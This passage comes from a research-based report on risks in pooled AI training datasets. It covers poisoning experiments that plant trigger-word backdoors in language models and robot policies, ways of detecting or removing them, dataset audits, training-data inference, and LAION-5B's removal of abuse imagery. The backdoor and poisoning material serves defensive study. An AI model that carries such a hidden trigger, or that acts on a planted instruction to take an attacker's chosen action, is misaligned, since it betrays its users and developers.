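| 50,000 | 0.025% | 1.7 billion | Rare string | 20.8% |
| 50,000 | 0.01% | 4 billion | Rare string | 0.8% |
| 2,500 | 0.0005% | 4 billion | Rare string | 1.4% |
| 250 | 0.00005% | 4 billion | File path | 0% |

Hu and colleagues also tried 250 documents in four runs with the smaller models, and the backdoor never fired in those either.

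Both studies found that poisoning a tiny share of the data can have an effect and that larger models are no harder to poison. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, larger models were easier to poison. Their results differ on whether 250 poisoned documents are enough. Document length explains part of the difference, since Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens and Hu and colleagues' about 200. But 2,500 of the shorter documents, which contain slightly more text than 250 of the longer ones, still produced a backdoor that worked on only 1.4% of prompts.

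The more important difference is in what the researchers planted and when they measured it. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that makes the model produce gibberish and measured it during pretraining. They did not test whether it would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Hu and colleagues planted a backdoor that triggers a specific action and measured it after all of that training. Hu and colleagues' results don't show whether 250 documents failed to plant the backdoor or whether clean training removed it.

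Hu and colleagues' results also do not show that a constant number of poisoned documents is enough for complex behaviour. The same 50,000 documents worked on 20.8% of prompts with one model and 0.8% with a larger model trained on more clean text. Single runs are weak evidence, though, because even at 0.1% poison, the three runs behind the 10.5% average ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%. A steward should therefore treat 250 documents as enough for a simple backdoor and assume that a complex one needs more, but should not rely on any particular number for the complex case.

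### False medical claims

An attacker can spread a falsehood without a trigger. Alber and colleagues tested this with medical misinformation in a paper published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025. They replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens with vaccine misinformation, using 2,000 articles that cost five dollars to generate, according to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*. The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that harmful answers rose by 4.8%, while scores on standard language benchmarks did not change. The effect is modest compared with a successful backdoor, but it can reach any patient who asks about vaccines.

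Alber and colleagues also built a filter that compares a model's answers with a database of biomedical facts. It caught 91.9% of the harmful content, and 81.3% of what it flagged was harmful. A filter like this protects users even if nobody finds the bad articles, but it needs a reliable database, which exists for few subjects outside medicine. Eric Oermann, a neurosurgeon whose team at NYU Langone did the work, attributes language models' vulnerability to their heavy reliance on unverified training data.

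### Poisoned robot recordings

Pooled robot datasets are much smaller than web collections, so a handful of recordings can matter. In *!Imperio, smolVLA*, Bühler and Schutera (2026) fine-tuned SmolVLA, the small model trained on community recordings, to place a Lego brick on a black square. They added zero, one or three poisoned recordings to 320 clean ones and tested the three resulting models on a real robot arm. The poisoned recordings were meant to make the robot stop doing its task when the instruction contained a trigger word.

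| Poisoned recordings | Success without the trigger word | Success with the trigger word |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 50% | 27.8% |
| 1 | About 50% | 6.7% |
| 3 | About 50% | 0% |

With three poisoned recordings, the arm moved to a fixed position and stayed there. With one, it moved plausibly but rarely finished the task. The odd word almost halved success even without poison (first row), so the fair comparison for one poisoned recording is 27.8% (25 of 90 attempts) against 6.7% (six of 90). That is still a large drop, but Bühler and Schutera trained only one model for each amount of poison, so chance differences between training runs may account for some of it.

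Nobody knows how the number of malicious recordings needed for an attack changes with the size of the dataset. Three were enough in Bühler and Schutera's experiment, where they made up about 1% of the data. They calculate that 1% of the 22,900 community recordings used to train SmolVLA would be about 230. But if the number needed stays constant, as it did for attacks that made language models output gibberish, three would be enough there too.

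A backdoor can also make a robot perform a movement the attacker chose. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, poisoned 1% of the data for a set of simulated tasks. With the trigger in view, the robot made the attacker's chosen movement 86.4% of the time, and without it the robot completed 95.2% of its normal tasks. Their attacker also controls part of the training process, so the result is an upper estimate of what someone could do by contributing data alone.

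*Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (2025) describes an attack closer to the threat a steward faces, since the attacker needs only minimal permission to edit a dataset. The attack adds a small visual mark to some images and leaves the recorded actions unchanged, so a check that the actions are valid, like the first stage of the MolmoAct2 team's filter, would not detect it.

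### Fixed snapshots and hashes

An attacker may not need to contribute anything if the pool lists links instead of storing files. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed that the content behind a link can change after the steward has listed it. When a website's owner stops paying for its address and the address expires, someone else can buy it and serve a different picture to every developer who downloads the dataset afterwards, while the caption in the list stays the same.

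Carlini and colleagues estimated that $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, a predecessor of LAION-5B. To test the effect, they replaced 1,000 images in their own copy, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and trained a model on it. The model gave a chosen image the wrong label in 60% of cases. They also bought a few expired web addresses for each of ten datasets and recorded who requested the missing images. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They looked for signs that anyone had done this and found none.

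The remedy is to publish a hash of each file when the steward first collects it, so that download software can discard any file that has changed. Six of the datasets have since added hashes. Checking them stops the attack completely if the original file was clean, but it also discards a lot of harmless data, because websites often resize or re-encode their pictures. Of 3.3 million images in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hash, so a developer who enforced the hashes would lose 62% of the images still available. A steward that stores the files itself, as MIDRC and Google DeepMind do, avoids both the attack and this loss.

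Fixed snapshots are vulnerable if the attacker knows when the steward will take them. Volunteers usually undo vandalism on Wikipedia within hours, but an edit made just before a snapshot stays in it permanently. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have poisoned up to 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles this way, if nothing limited the number of edits. They proposed holding each snapshot for a day and applying the corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. Lengthening the delay from five minutes to a day would raise the share of vandalism that editors catch from 50% to 90%. An attacker with many fake accounts could get around some versions of this defence by repeating the edits.

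Hashes, snapshots and signatures are no help if the record was bad when the steward first received it.

### Caps per contributor and identity checks

A steward might instead limit how much any one contributor can supply. The obvious rule is a maximum share of the pool, but that fails if the number of bad records an attacker needs is constant. Suppose the cap is a share c of a pool of N records, and an attack needs k bad records. The cap stops a single attacker only while

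c × N < k

and so only while the pool has fewer than k/c records. With k = 250 and a cap of 0.1%, the limit is 250,000 records.

| Records in the pool | Records a 0.1% cap allows | Share that 250 records make up |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 | 0.25% |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 0.025% |
| 1 billion | 1 million | 0.000025% |

In the largest pool, the attacker may contribute 4,000 times as many records as the attack needs. A cap on the share still limits the general loss of quality that Halder and colleagues measured, because that loss does depend on ε.

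A cap on the number of records avoids this problem, but it discards honest contributors' data and is easy to evade. The filtered community data for MolmoAct2 came from 377 users, who supplied about 100 recordings each on average. To keep every user below the three recordings that disabled Bühler and Schutera's robot, the cap would have to be two, which would discard about 98% of the data. An attacker could also evade a cap by using several accounts. If the cap were 100 documents per account, three accounts would be enough to contribute 250.

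A cap on each person's contributions works only if the steward can tell whether two accounts belong to the same person. Medical pools can do this because each hospital signs an agreement. An attacker would have to corrupt someone inside a hospital or break into its systems. The agreement also gives the steward someone to question afterwards, but it doesn't limit the damage, because an admitted hospital may send thousands of records.

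Identity checks are nearly useless for web collections because even a trustworthy site's pages may contain text by strangers. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found public comments on 3.4% of 181,857 Common Crawl pages. A provenance record that names only the website would attribute those comments to the wrong author.

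### Filtering

An attacker can compensate for a filter by submitting more poisoned records. If the filter removes a share r of them, an attacker who needs k in the pool has to submit k/(1 − r). For example, an attacker who needs 250 records in the pool has to submit 25,000 if the filter removes 99%.

Graf and colleagues estimated the whole chain for planted web comments without posting any on real sites. Besides the 3.4% of pages with comments, they found that 71.9% of planted comments survived when software extracted the text from the page, and that 5.5% of those then passed the filters for language and quality:

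0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

An attacker would have to try posting on about 190,000 pages to get 250 comments into the training data. Graf and colleagues consider that feasible with software that posts automatically. The figure is based on a single open set of filters, and some sites may block such software in ways that their saved pages don't show.

The filters also did little to distinguish poisoned comments from ordinary ones, 7.2% of which passed. They score the whole page, so a false claim under a good article benefits from the article's quality. Graf and colleagues suggest that developers remove comments or filter them separately, and that websites require a login and limit how often one visitor can post. Removing comments is a better defence than trying to recognise each bad one. It would block this route completely, though some useful discussion would be lost.

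Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training on it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed gibberish and similar unnatural strings, but about two thirds of the false claims survived. Hu and colleagues' most effective poison would also be hard to filter, because it read like ordinary technical prose.

### Later clean training

Developers nearly always train a pretrained model further on data they chose more carefully, which might erase whatever an attacker planted. The evidence is mixed:

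- Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that switched a model's language, then continued pretraining on clean text. The backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison.
- Graf and colleagues taught models to favour one company over its rival. At 0.1% poison, this moved the preferences of a model with 709 million parameters by 20.7 percentage points, and clean fine-tuning cut the shift to 0.9. In their smallest model, 7.4 of 18.6 points remained.
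- Hu and colleagues' file-path backdoor worked on 92.0% of prompts after the first stage of clean training and 92.7% after the last.
- *Thought-Transfer* (2026) reports an attack on the fine-tuning data of a reasoning model that succeeded 81% of the time, and 80% after further clean fine-tuning.

Graf and colleagues found that clean training worked better on larger models, but Hu and colleagues found that larger models kept more of the backdoor. The form of the poison may explain the difference. When Hu and colleagues tried a second design, closer to Graf's, it worked on only 3.2% of prompts with the 4-billion-parameter model. Erasing a preference between two companies also differs from erasing a response to a trigger that never appears in clean data. No experiment has yet compared the two directly.

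A steward can't count on later training, because whether it works depends on a design that only the attacker knows. Hu and colleagues recommend that developers also restrict what an agent may do and check risky commands before they run. These measures can work without anyone knowing the trigger, but only the developer or the user can apply them, because the steward has no control over a trained model.

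## What do audits find, and what do they miss?

An audit looks for faults after data have passed intake checks and entered a pool. Its findings depend mainly on whether the auditor can see the steward's process, the released data, or only a model trained on them. Audits of released data often find faults that the steward's filters missed, as long as the faults are common or the auditor knows what to search for. They will probably miss a few hundred planted records in a very large pool. Audits of a model alone are weaker still, because current tests can't reliably show which data the model was trained on.

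| What the auditor examines | Who can do it | Who is likely to pay |
|---|---|---|
| The process: agreements, filters, rejected data, correspondence with contributors | The steward, or someone the steward admits | The steward or its funder |
| The released data | Anyone who may download them | Research funders, or a company that wants to use the data |
| A trained model | Anyone who can query it, for some tests; only someone with the weights, for others | The owner of the data, a research funder or the developer |

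Only a process audit can show what a steward rejected or why. The team behind INCISIVE, the European cancer imaging project, could also ask the hospitals to fix the leftover patient details it found. Outsiders, such as the volunteers who audited dataset licences, have to work with what the steward published.

### Personal documents in CommonPool

CommonPool is a collection of links to 12.8 billion captioned web images, released in 2023 as part of DataComp, a project for comparing ways to select training data. Like LAION-5B, it takes its links from Common Crawl, and the two datasets overlap substantially. For *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) searched CommonPool for personal information.

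In April 2025 the researchers downloaded the project's small version, a random 0.1% sample with 12.8 million entries. Software extracted any text inside the images, and a Microsoft tool called Presidio searched that text and the captions for names, addresses and identity numbers. Keyword searches added more candidates. Presidio often mistook random digits for identity numbers, so the researchers checked the flagged images by eye and counted only those they could confirm.

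Auditors found credit cards with names and security codes, driver's licences, passports, social security numbers and birth certificates. One photograph showed an unconscious child in a hospital bed, with the child's full name and condition in the caption. Another 142 entries linked a person's full name to their religion, race or sexual orientation.

Hong and colleagues measured two types of personal image more carefully. For job applications, a keyword search produced 3,634 images, and 805 of them showed a legible and apparently real résumé or cover letter. They then looked for each applicant online and accepted a match if at least three details agreed, such as a job title, a city and a graduation year, which left 168. The sample was a thousandth of the pool, so the best estimate for the whole pool is 168,000, with a range of 136,000 to 200,000. Their headline figure of "at least 136,000"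 is the bottom of that range. Even the top is probably too low, because the search missed résumés without the English keywords and the count left out people with no public profile.

The other measurement tested CommonPool's face blurring. The researchers ran Amazon's face detector on 100,000 random images and found 1,445 in which it reported a face and CommonPool's own detector had reported none. By eye, they confirmed human faces in 854 of them:

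854 / 100,000 × 12.8 billion ≈ 109 million

The range is 100 to 119 million faces. Most were smaller than 400 pixels in area (about 20 by 20), so many would be hard to recognise, but many others were clear.

The automatic filters missed all this for several reasons. CommonPool's curators filtered for sexual and toxic content and for faces, but ran no tool to remove identity numbers or email addresses. In their comparison, the face detector they chose found 90.5% of faces, while Amazon's found 93.8%. Hong and colleagues suggest that the curators chose it because it was fast and free. The faces it missed tended to be smaller and in darker images. Blurring a face also leaves any name in the caption, and some photographs carried precise map coordinates in their metadata. CommonPool has 12.8 billion entries, so even a filter that fails on one in a thousand would let through 12.8 million.

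In the audit, 21.4% of the links no longer worked, and in 19% of those cases the website refused access. A developer who downloaded CommonPool in 2023 may still have those images, so the auditors could not see everything that models have trained on.

### Wrong labels and missing documentation in medical images

Most large collections of chest X-rays get their labels from software that reads radiologists' reports, without anyone looking at the images again. Agudelo-Londoño, Pino-Román and colleagues (2026), in *When Repository Labels Are Not Image-Level Truth*, checked these labels for one diagnosis, an enlarged heart, in the widely used MIMIC-CXR collection. The labels identified only 1% of the cases that radiologists confirmed on the images. Nearly half of the studies labelled "No Finding" showed an enlarged heart.

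Most disagreements arose because the report did not mention the heart, and few because it called the heart normal. A radiologist writing for a colleague may reasonably leave out a condition they both already know, so a report can serve the patient well and still produce a wrong label. The 1% figure applies to a single diagnosis, and labels for more urgent findings may be more accurate.

Labels can also come from the wrong date. *Leakage- and Label-Aware Benchmarking of Class-Imbalance Strategies for Multimodal Chest X-Ray* (2026) audited 29,083 X-rays whose labels came from hospital diagnosis codes. Some were labeled positive for a disease that the hospital recorded only at a later admission, so a model trained on them is taught to detect a disease that may not have been present when the X-ray was taken.

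An auditor can check everything in a small dataset. *Deep Learning for Schatzker Classification on Anteroposterior Radiographs* checked all 186 patients in a release of knee fracture X-rays. For four of them, the fracture type in the image file contradicted the spreadsheet. The published average age was 45.9, but the average in the data was 43.6. The release included CT scans for only 150 patients, and whether a patient had one was strongly associated with the type of fracture, so a model could use the presence of a scan as a shortcut to predict the type.

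Some audits find that a dataset's labels are mostly reliable. Two pathologists reviewed 1,555 randomly chosen tissue images for *A multi-task and explainable swin transformer framework for cross-scale computational pathology*. Their agreement with the labels was 0.82, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

Missing documentation is harder to notice than a wrong label. The EMBED collection holds 398,458 mammograms, but its makers did not record which ones show breast implants or the metal markers that technicians stick on the skin. *Radio-opaque artefacts in digital mammography* (2024) had to label 22,012 images to find out. Demographic details are often missing too. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues found none in the four public fetal ultrasound datasets they examined, so nobody can use those datasets to check whether a model works equally well for different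 ethnic groups.

To keep such findings from getting lost, Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues started a "living review", a database that links datasets to what other researchers later found out about them. The first version connects 16 datasets of skin lesions and chest X-rays to 24 later findings, including shortcuts and new annotations. Anyone may contribute, but nobody yet checks contributions for accuracy, a weakness the review shares with open pools.

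*Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes relabelling whole collections by hand as impractical, so an auditor usually has to work from a sample.

### How many records must an auditor inspect?

If a share p of the records is bad, the chance that n random picks miss all of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the auditor needs

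1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≥ 0.95

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works when p is small.

| Share of bad records | Records to inspect |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 250 in a billion | About 12 million |

A small audit can find common faults. For *Clinical temporal relation extraction with long-context transformers*, a physician checked 200 labels that software had assigned to pairs of events in hospital notes and judged 40 of them wrong. This puts the error rate between 15% and 26%, assuming the 200 labels were typical and the physician was right.

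Planted records are at the other extreme. Inspecting 12 million records at ten seconds each would take one person about 17 years of full-time work. The formula also assumes the auditor recognises every bad record on sight. If the auditor recognises only half, the number of records to inspect doubles. Even the CommonPool audit, which covered 12.8 million entries, would have had only a 22% chance of including any of 250 records planted in the full pool.

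Targeted search finds faults with less checking than random sampling when the auditor knows what the fault looks like. Hong and colleagues confirmed 168 job applications among 12.8 million entries, so an auditor sampling at random would have to check about 229,000 entries for a 95% chance of seeing one. Checking 64 of the 3,634 images that their keywords found would give the same chance. In general, if a search narrows the pool to a share f of its records and keeps a share r of the bad ones, the number of records the auditor has to check falls by a factor of r/f.

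But r is usually unknown, because auditors don't see what the search left out. *A feature pyramid classifier for Trypanosoma cruzi in smartphone blood smear microscopy* provides an example, using images labeled for the parasite that causes Chagas disease. Three epidemiologists reviewed all 44 images on which a trained model disagreed with the label, and they overturned nine of the labels. They also reviewed 40 images on which the model and the label agreed, and they disagreed with the label on five of the 20 marked as free of the parasite. An auditor who checked only the images where the model disagreed with the label would have missed those five.

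Targeted search also can't measure how common a fault is. In the mammogram study, 22% of the labelled images had circular skin markers, but the team had used a model to choose many of those images, so the figure isn't a reliable estimate for EMBED as a whole. Still, the team was sensible to label a random subset first, which can reveal unexpected faults, and then use what it had learned to find more.

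Provenance records help an auditor only if the auditor has reason to suspect some contributors more than others. Suppose 1,000 contributors supply 1,000 records each, and one of them plants 250 bad ones. Inspecting 11 records from every contributor gives a 95% chance of finding a bad record, but that takes 11,000 inspections, almost as many as the 12,000 needed when sampling the whole pool at random. If the auditor can narrow the suspects to 50 new accounts, inspecting 550 records gives the same chance.

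### Testing whether a model was trained on a dataset

Sometimes an outsider has only the finished model and wants to know whether the developer trained it on a particular dataset. A hospital that forbade commercial use would want to know this, as would anyone who suspects that a model has already seen its test questions. The usual method, dataset inference, relies on the fact that models tend to predict text from their training data slightly better than similar new text. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, ran it in these steps:

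1. Collect texts from the suspect dataset and comparison texts that the model has never seen.
2. Measure how well the model predicts each text, for example by its perplexity.
3. Use some of the texts to learn which combination of measures best separates the two sets.
4. Test on the remaining texts whether the model predicts the suspect ones better by more than chance would explain.

The last step gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if the model had trained on neither set. Zarzecki and colleagues counted a value below 0.1 as a detection. At that threshold, even a test that works as intended wrongly accuses one innocent developer in ten. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) argued that tests for single records should be judged at false positive rates of 0.1% or less. Most earlier tests did poorly by that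 standard.

The main problem is the comparison set, and a stricter threshold does not solve it. If the comparison texts differ from the suspect ones in topic, difficulty or style, the model may predict one set better for that reason alone. Zarzecki and colleagues tested OLMo 2, a language model whose developers disclose its training data. They used the official test questions of two benchmarks, MMLU and DROP, as the comparison for those benchmarks' training questions. OLMo 2 had trained on neither benchmark, yet the method indicated that all three sizes had trained on both. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) found that even small differences between blog posts caused many false positives.

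Zarzecki and colleagues tested three methods for detecting training data on 25 models and got the right answer in 201 of 335 cases. The methods also missed real training data. Dataset inference failed to detect one set of medical exam questions in any of the seven medical models tested. The researchers mostly used default settings, so careful tuning might improve the results, but they concluded that such tests cannot yet replace transparent provenance records.

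Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, make the stronger argument that auditors have no sound way to estimate how often a test wrongly implicates a developer. Estimating this directly requires knowing how the same model would behave without the disputed data. Nobody outside the company knows the rest of the training data, and retraining a large model would cost too much anyway. Auditors therefore compare the disputed text with text the model was not trained on, but the two differ in other ways too. Articles published after the model's training ended discuss newer events, and an author's unpublished drafts are less polished than the final text.

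Publication causes a further problem, because a model can learn a book's details from other texts that discuss it. Suppose J. K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random and could equally have called him Leo Osborne. A model that never trained on the books would still predict "Harry Potter" better than "Leo Osborne", because it would have learned the name from reviews and encyclopedia articles. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that tests often mistook close neighbours of a training record for training records, a related weakness that would let the accused developer discredit the auditor in court.

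Zhang and colleagues recommend evidence that doesn't need a comparison set of this kind. Before releasing data, its owner can hide in it a code, called a canary, drawn at random from N possible codes. If the canary is among the k codes the model predicts best, the chance of a false accusation is at most k/N. With a million possible codes and a rank in the top 1,000, that is 0.1%. The owner can also add a statistical watermark to the text, or show that the model reproduces a long, distinctive passage word for word. A steward could give each sub-dataset its own canary, but must add it before anyone downloads the data, and a developer's filters may remove it.

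### What access to the weights adds

An auditor with the model's weights can examine what the model learned as well as what it outputs. *idSCD* (Gobeajă, Hodoroagă and colleagues, 2026) uses shortcuts as fingerprints. These shortcuts are chance pairings of words and labels that a model learns from one particular dataset.

The method lists thousands of keywords and measures how closely the model's internal representation of each one aligns with each label. The resulting table of numbers is the model's fingerprint. The auditor then trains a reference model on the suspect dataset alone, fingerprints it the same way, and calculates the correlation between the two fingerprints. A high correlation suggests the suspect dataset was part of the original model's training data.

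Gobeajă and colleagues tested this on text classifiers with 14 million parameters. For datasets labelled by emotion, the method reached an AUC of 0.980, about 8% better than the best alternative. For medical abstracts, it beat every alternative by more than 60%. But they had made the medical datasets by splitting one collection into five topics, which favours a method based on keywords. On texts by non-native English speakers, where the datasets shared fewer keywords, it did about 3% worse than the best alternative.

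The method doesn't require auditors to find unseen comparison texts, but it can still lead to false accusations. Gobeajă and colleagues warn that a near-duplicate of the suspect dataset may also produce a high score. This is a serious limitation for pooled data, because the same records often circulate under several names. An AUC also summarises performance over all possible thresholds, but an auditor judging a single model has to pick one threshold. The method needs datasets that share a set of labels, and nobody has yet shown that it works on a large language model.

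### Legal limits on what an auditor may look at

Anyone who downloads a pool to look for private information then holds that information. Hong and colleagues argue that privacy law can therefore apply to anyone who obtains CommonPool, including researchers. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data even on a public website. It relaxes some duties for research but still requires safeguards. Hong and colleagues kept the images on a secure server and altered their published examples so that readers could not find the people in them. These precautions protect people's privacy but make it harder for others to check the findings.

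Contracts can rule out some audits. The agreement for MAGIC, the European stroke repository, forbids attempts to re-identify patients. The rule is sensible for ordinary users, but it would also stop an auditor from testing whether the de-identification works. Matching résumés to online profiles, as Hong and colleagues did, would break such a rule. A steward could solve this by exempting named auditors who agree to report only to the steward and the hospitals.

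Criminal law limits audits for child sexual abuse images. Possessing these images is a crime in most countries, and US federal law has no general exception for researchers, so an auditor can't download a suspicious sample and look at it. The auditor can instead have an authorised organisation compare the images' hashes with lists of known illegal material and confirm any matches. This finds only images already on a list or close copies of them. A law that licensed a few auditors to look for this material under supervision would protect children better than one that discourages everybody from looking.

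### What makes an audit count?

Under Bovens's definition of accountability, an audit makes a steward accountable only if someone can question the steward about the result and the steward faces consequences. That requires an auditor who does not depend on the steward for money or approval. The auditor also needs access, and outsiders usually see less than insiders. As a compromise, a steward could run an outside auditor's software on unreleased records in a closed environment, like the one MIDRC uses to test developers' algorithms.

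The auditor should be free to publish the method, sample size and error rates without the steward's consent, even when the bad records must stay confidential. An audit that reports "no problems found" is of little use unless it gives the number of records inspected. By the calculation above, a random sample of 300 records with no faults is still compatible with a fault in 1% of the pool.

Stewards most often have no duty to respond to reported problems. Hong and colleagues recount that when someone found their medical records in LAION-5B and asked for their removal, one of the dataset's creators replied that the website hosting the images was responsible. A steward could instead commit to answering every documented report by a fixed date, with either a correction or published reasons for refusing one. The steward could also commit to linking the report from the dataset's download page. This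 would take much less work than the audit, and developers would learn about the faulty records before training on them.

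## Can a pool be corrected after it has been copied?

A steward can correct its own version of a pool, but it can usually only ask others to correct their copies, and it can ask them directly only if it knows who they are. Even if everyone complies, models already trained on the pool stay the same. LAION faced this problem with LAION-5B, which anyone could download. UK Biobank, which holds health data on half a million British volunteers, faces it with researchers who signed a contract.

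### LAION-5B's withdrawal and return

LAION had warnings of problems before it published LAION-5B in 2022. Messages on its public chat server show that its leaders knew in 2021 that they might be collecting child sexual abuse images, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed*. LAION filtered for such images before it released LAION-400M, a much smaller dataset, that year. That October, an audit of LAION-400M, *Multimodal datasets* (2021), described serious problems with how LAION had released it and recommended a stricter licence to limit its use outside research.

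David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory then searched LAION-5B for abuse images. Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, combined four methods:

- PhotoDNA, a Microsoft tool, computes a "perceptual" hash, which changes little when someone resizes or recompresses a picture. Thiel compared these hashes with databases of known abuse images.
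- Cryptographic hashes find only exact copies of known images.
- A nearest-neighbour search looks for the entries most similar to a given image, such as a known match.
- Classifiers, which are models trained to sort images, estimate whether an unfamiliar image shows abuse.

The last two methods can find images that nobody has reported before. According to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the researchers did not view the abuse images. They reported matches to child-protection bodies in the United States and Canada, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed them where it could. Outside bodies validated 1,008 of the 3,226 suspected items. The other 2,218 were unconfirmed but not necessarily harmless.

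On 19 December 2023 LAION took down the dataset and every derived version it could reach, and urged anyone with a copy to delete or clean it. LAION (2024) complained that it had learned of the findings from Bloomberg, one day before the report came out, although Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or even months. The complaint is fair, since an earlier private warning would have stopped new downloads sooner, though it would have made no difference to people who already had the data.

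LAION could not lawfully inspect the suspicious images, so in 2024 it compared hashes of the original pictures with lists of hashes from three sources. It had computed its own hashes in early 2023 to defend against the link-swapping attack that Carlini and colleagues described.

| Date | Source | Hashes supplied | Matching links |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 March | Canadian Centre for Child Protection | 14 million | 1,129 |
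| 26 March | Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity | 2.2 million | 18 |
| 24 April | Thiel | 3,114 | 1,714 |

These matches add up to 2,861, but LAION counted 2,236 links in all, presumably because the lists overlapped. It removed those links, along with links from a list of 399 that Human Rights Watch had reported for exposing children's private information.

LAION's software had scored each image for how likely it was to be unsafe, and most of the images Thiel found scored above 0.95. LAION then made a much broader cut, removing every entry above that score whose text also contained suspicious keywords, about 65 million entries. It released the result on 30 August 2024 as Re-LAION-5B, with a stricter version that leaves out about 176 million entries to remove most sexual images.

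LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound on the links to abuse images known to its partners, because many of the links were probably dead. The original pool could have contained more abuse images than that, since exact hashes miss resized pictures and no list includes images that nobody has reported. At least 1,400 of Thiel's hashes matched nothing in LAION's records, possibly because websites had since re-encoded the pictures. The broader cut may have removed some of these.

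### Comparing an old copy with the new version

Someone with an old copy of LAION-5B can clean it without knowing which links were illegal. Re-LAION-5B contains only entries from the original, so the holder compares the two lists and deletes whatever is missing from the new one:

entries to delete = old list − new list

A developer who has downloaded the pictures also deletes those from the removed links. The same comparison works for a smaller dataset made from LAION-5B, as long as its entries still include the original links.

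LAION says the new list is safe to publish because the few illegal links are hidden among millions of others. That is mostly right, but comparing the new list with the original does help someone looking for the illegal images. In the original pool, about one entry in 2.6 million was one of the 2,236 illegal links. Among the 65 million removed entries, about one in 29,000 is, so the comparison narrows the search 90-fold. LAION's decision still seems right, because many of the links are dead and the alternative was to leave people who had copies without a way to clean them.

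### What remains in trained models

Cleaning the pool did not change the models already trained on it. Thiel praised LAION's work but said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models", according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. One of these was an older, lightly filtered version of the image generator Stable Diffusion, which the Stanford researchers had called the most popular model for making explicit images. The company Runway removed it from Hugging Face the day before LAION released the cleaned dataset, and described the removal as a planned retirement of old models. A researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, had asked Runway days earlier why the model was still available.

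Hosting sites can also remove such models, as the child-safety charity Thorn recommends in Partnership on AI's *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials*. That stops new downloads from the site but does not remove copies people already have.

Retraining on a pool without the 2,236 links might not solve the problem either. Thiel's report, as quoted by 404 Media, noted that a model can produce abuse images by combining what it has learned about children with what it has learned about sex. The known images probably still had some influence on models, especially where several copies of one image reinforced a particular victim's likeness. The stricter version of Re-LAION-5B, which leaves out most sexual images, therefore addresses a model's ability to produce abuse images more directly than removing the known links does.

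### Datasets that outlive their withdrawal

If n people hold copies of a dataset and each independently deletes theirs with probability q, the chance that every copy disappears is qⁿ. With 1,500 holders who are each 99.9% likely to delete their copy, that chance is only 22%. One remaining copy on a public site is enough for the dataset to spread again.

DukeMTMC is a typical case of a dataset that remained available after it was withdrawn. Researchers made it using footage from eight surveillance cameras on Duke University's campus in 2014, without the consent of the people filmed. After press coverage, it went offline on 2 June 2019, but *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020) reports that it and versions derived from it were still free to download. MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of celebrities' faces, also remained on the file-sharing site Academic Torrents after its creators withdrew it, according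 to *An Ethical Highlighter for People-Centric Dataset Creation* (2020).

Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021) studied both datasets. *Automating Ambiguity* (2022) summarises their finding that, months after the retractions, published papers had used the datasets hundreds of times. Some of the researchers who used them may not have known about the withdrawal. *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022) describes derived versions with masks added to the faces to improve face recognition during the pandemic, and notes that such versions can lose the original's warnings. The medical collections republished under new names create the same problem, because someone who knows the data by another name won't recognise that a notice about the original applies to it.

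Use of a withdrawn dataset may decline over time. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) cites an earlier count of 21 GitHub projects that still used MS-Celeb-1M after its withdrawal, and found only four in December 2022. But the later search relied partly on Google after a search of GitHub found none, so it may have missed some.

A withdrawal also has no effect on pools that other stewards built from the same source. CommonPool, for example, shares many of LAION-5B's links, but LAION's correction changes CommonPool only if someone applies it there.

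*Multimodal datasets* argues that closing a dataset after an audit is often counterproductive because it does little about the underlying problems. This is a good argument for repairing a pool like LAION-5B, where the known illegal links were a tiny share and researchers can continue to inspect the rest. It is much weaker for DukeMTMC, because nobody in the footage had agreed to be in it, so removing everyone who hadn't consented would have left almost nothing.

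### Controlled access at UK Biobank

A steward that approves each user at least knows whom to contact. UK Biobank opened its data to approved researchers in 2012. It removed names and other direct identifiers and let researchers download the data once their institutions had signed an agreement to keep it secure and delete it when the project ended. Since 2024, nearly all new projects have had to use UK Biobank's online platform instead.

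About 1,500 institutions had permission to download data under the old system. After an investigation by a committee of its board, UK Biobank (2026) reported in June that around 700 institutions whose agreements had expired had still not confirmed deletion, even though UK Biobank knew whom to ask.

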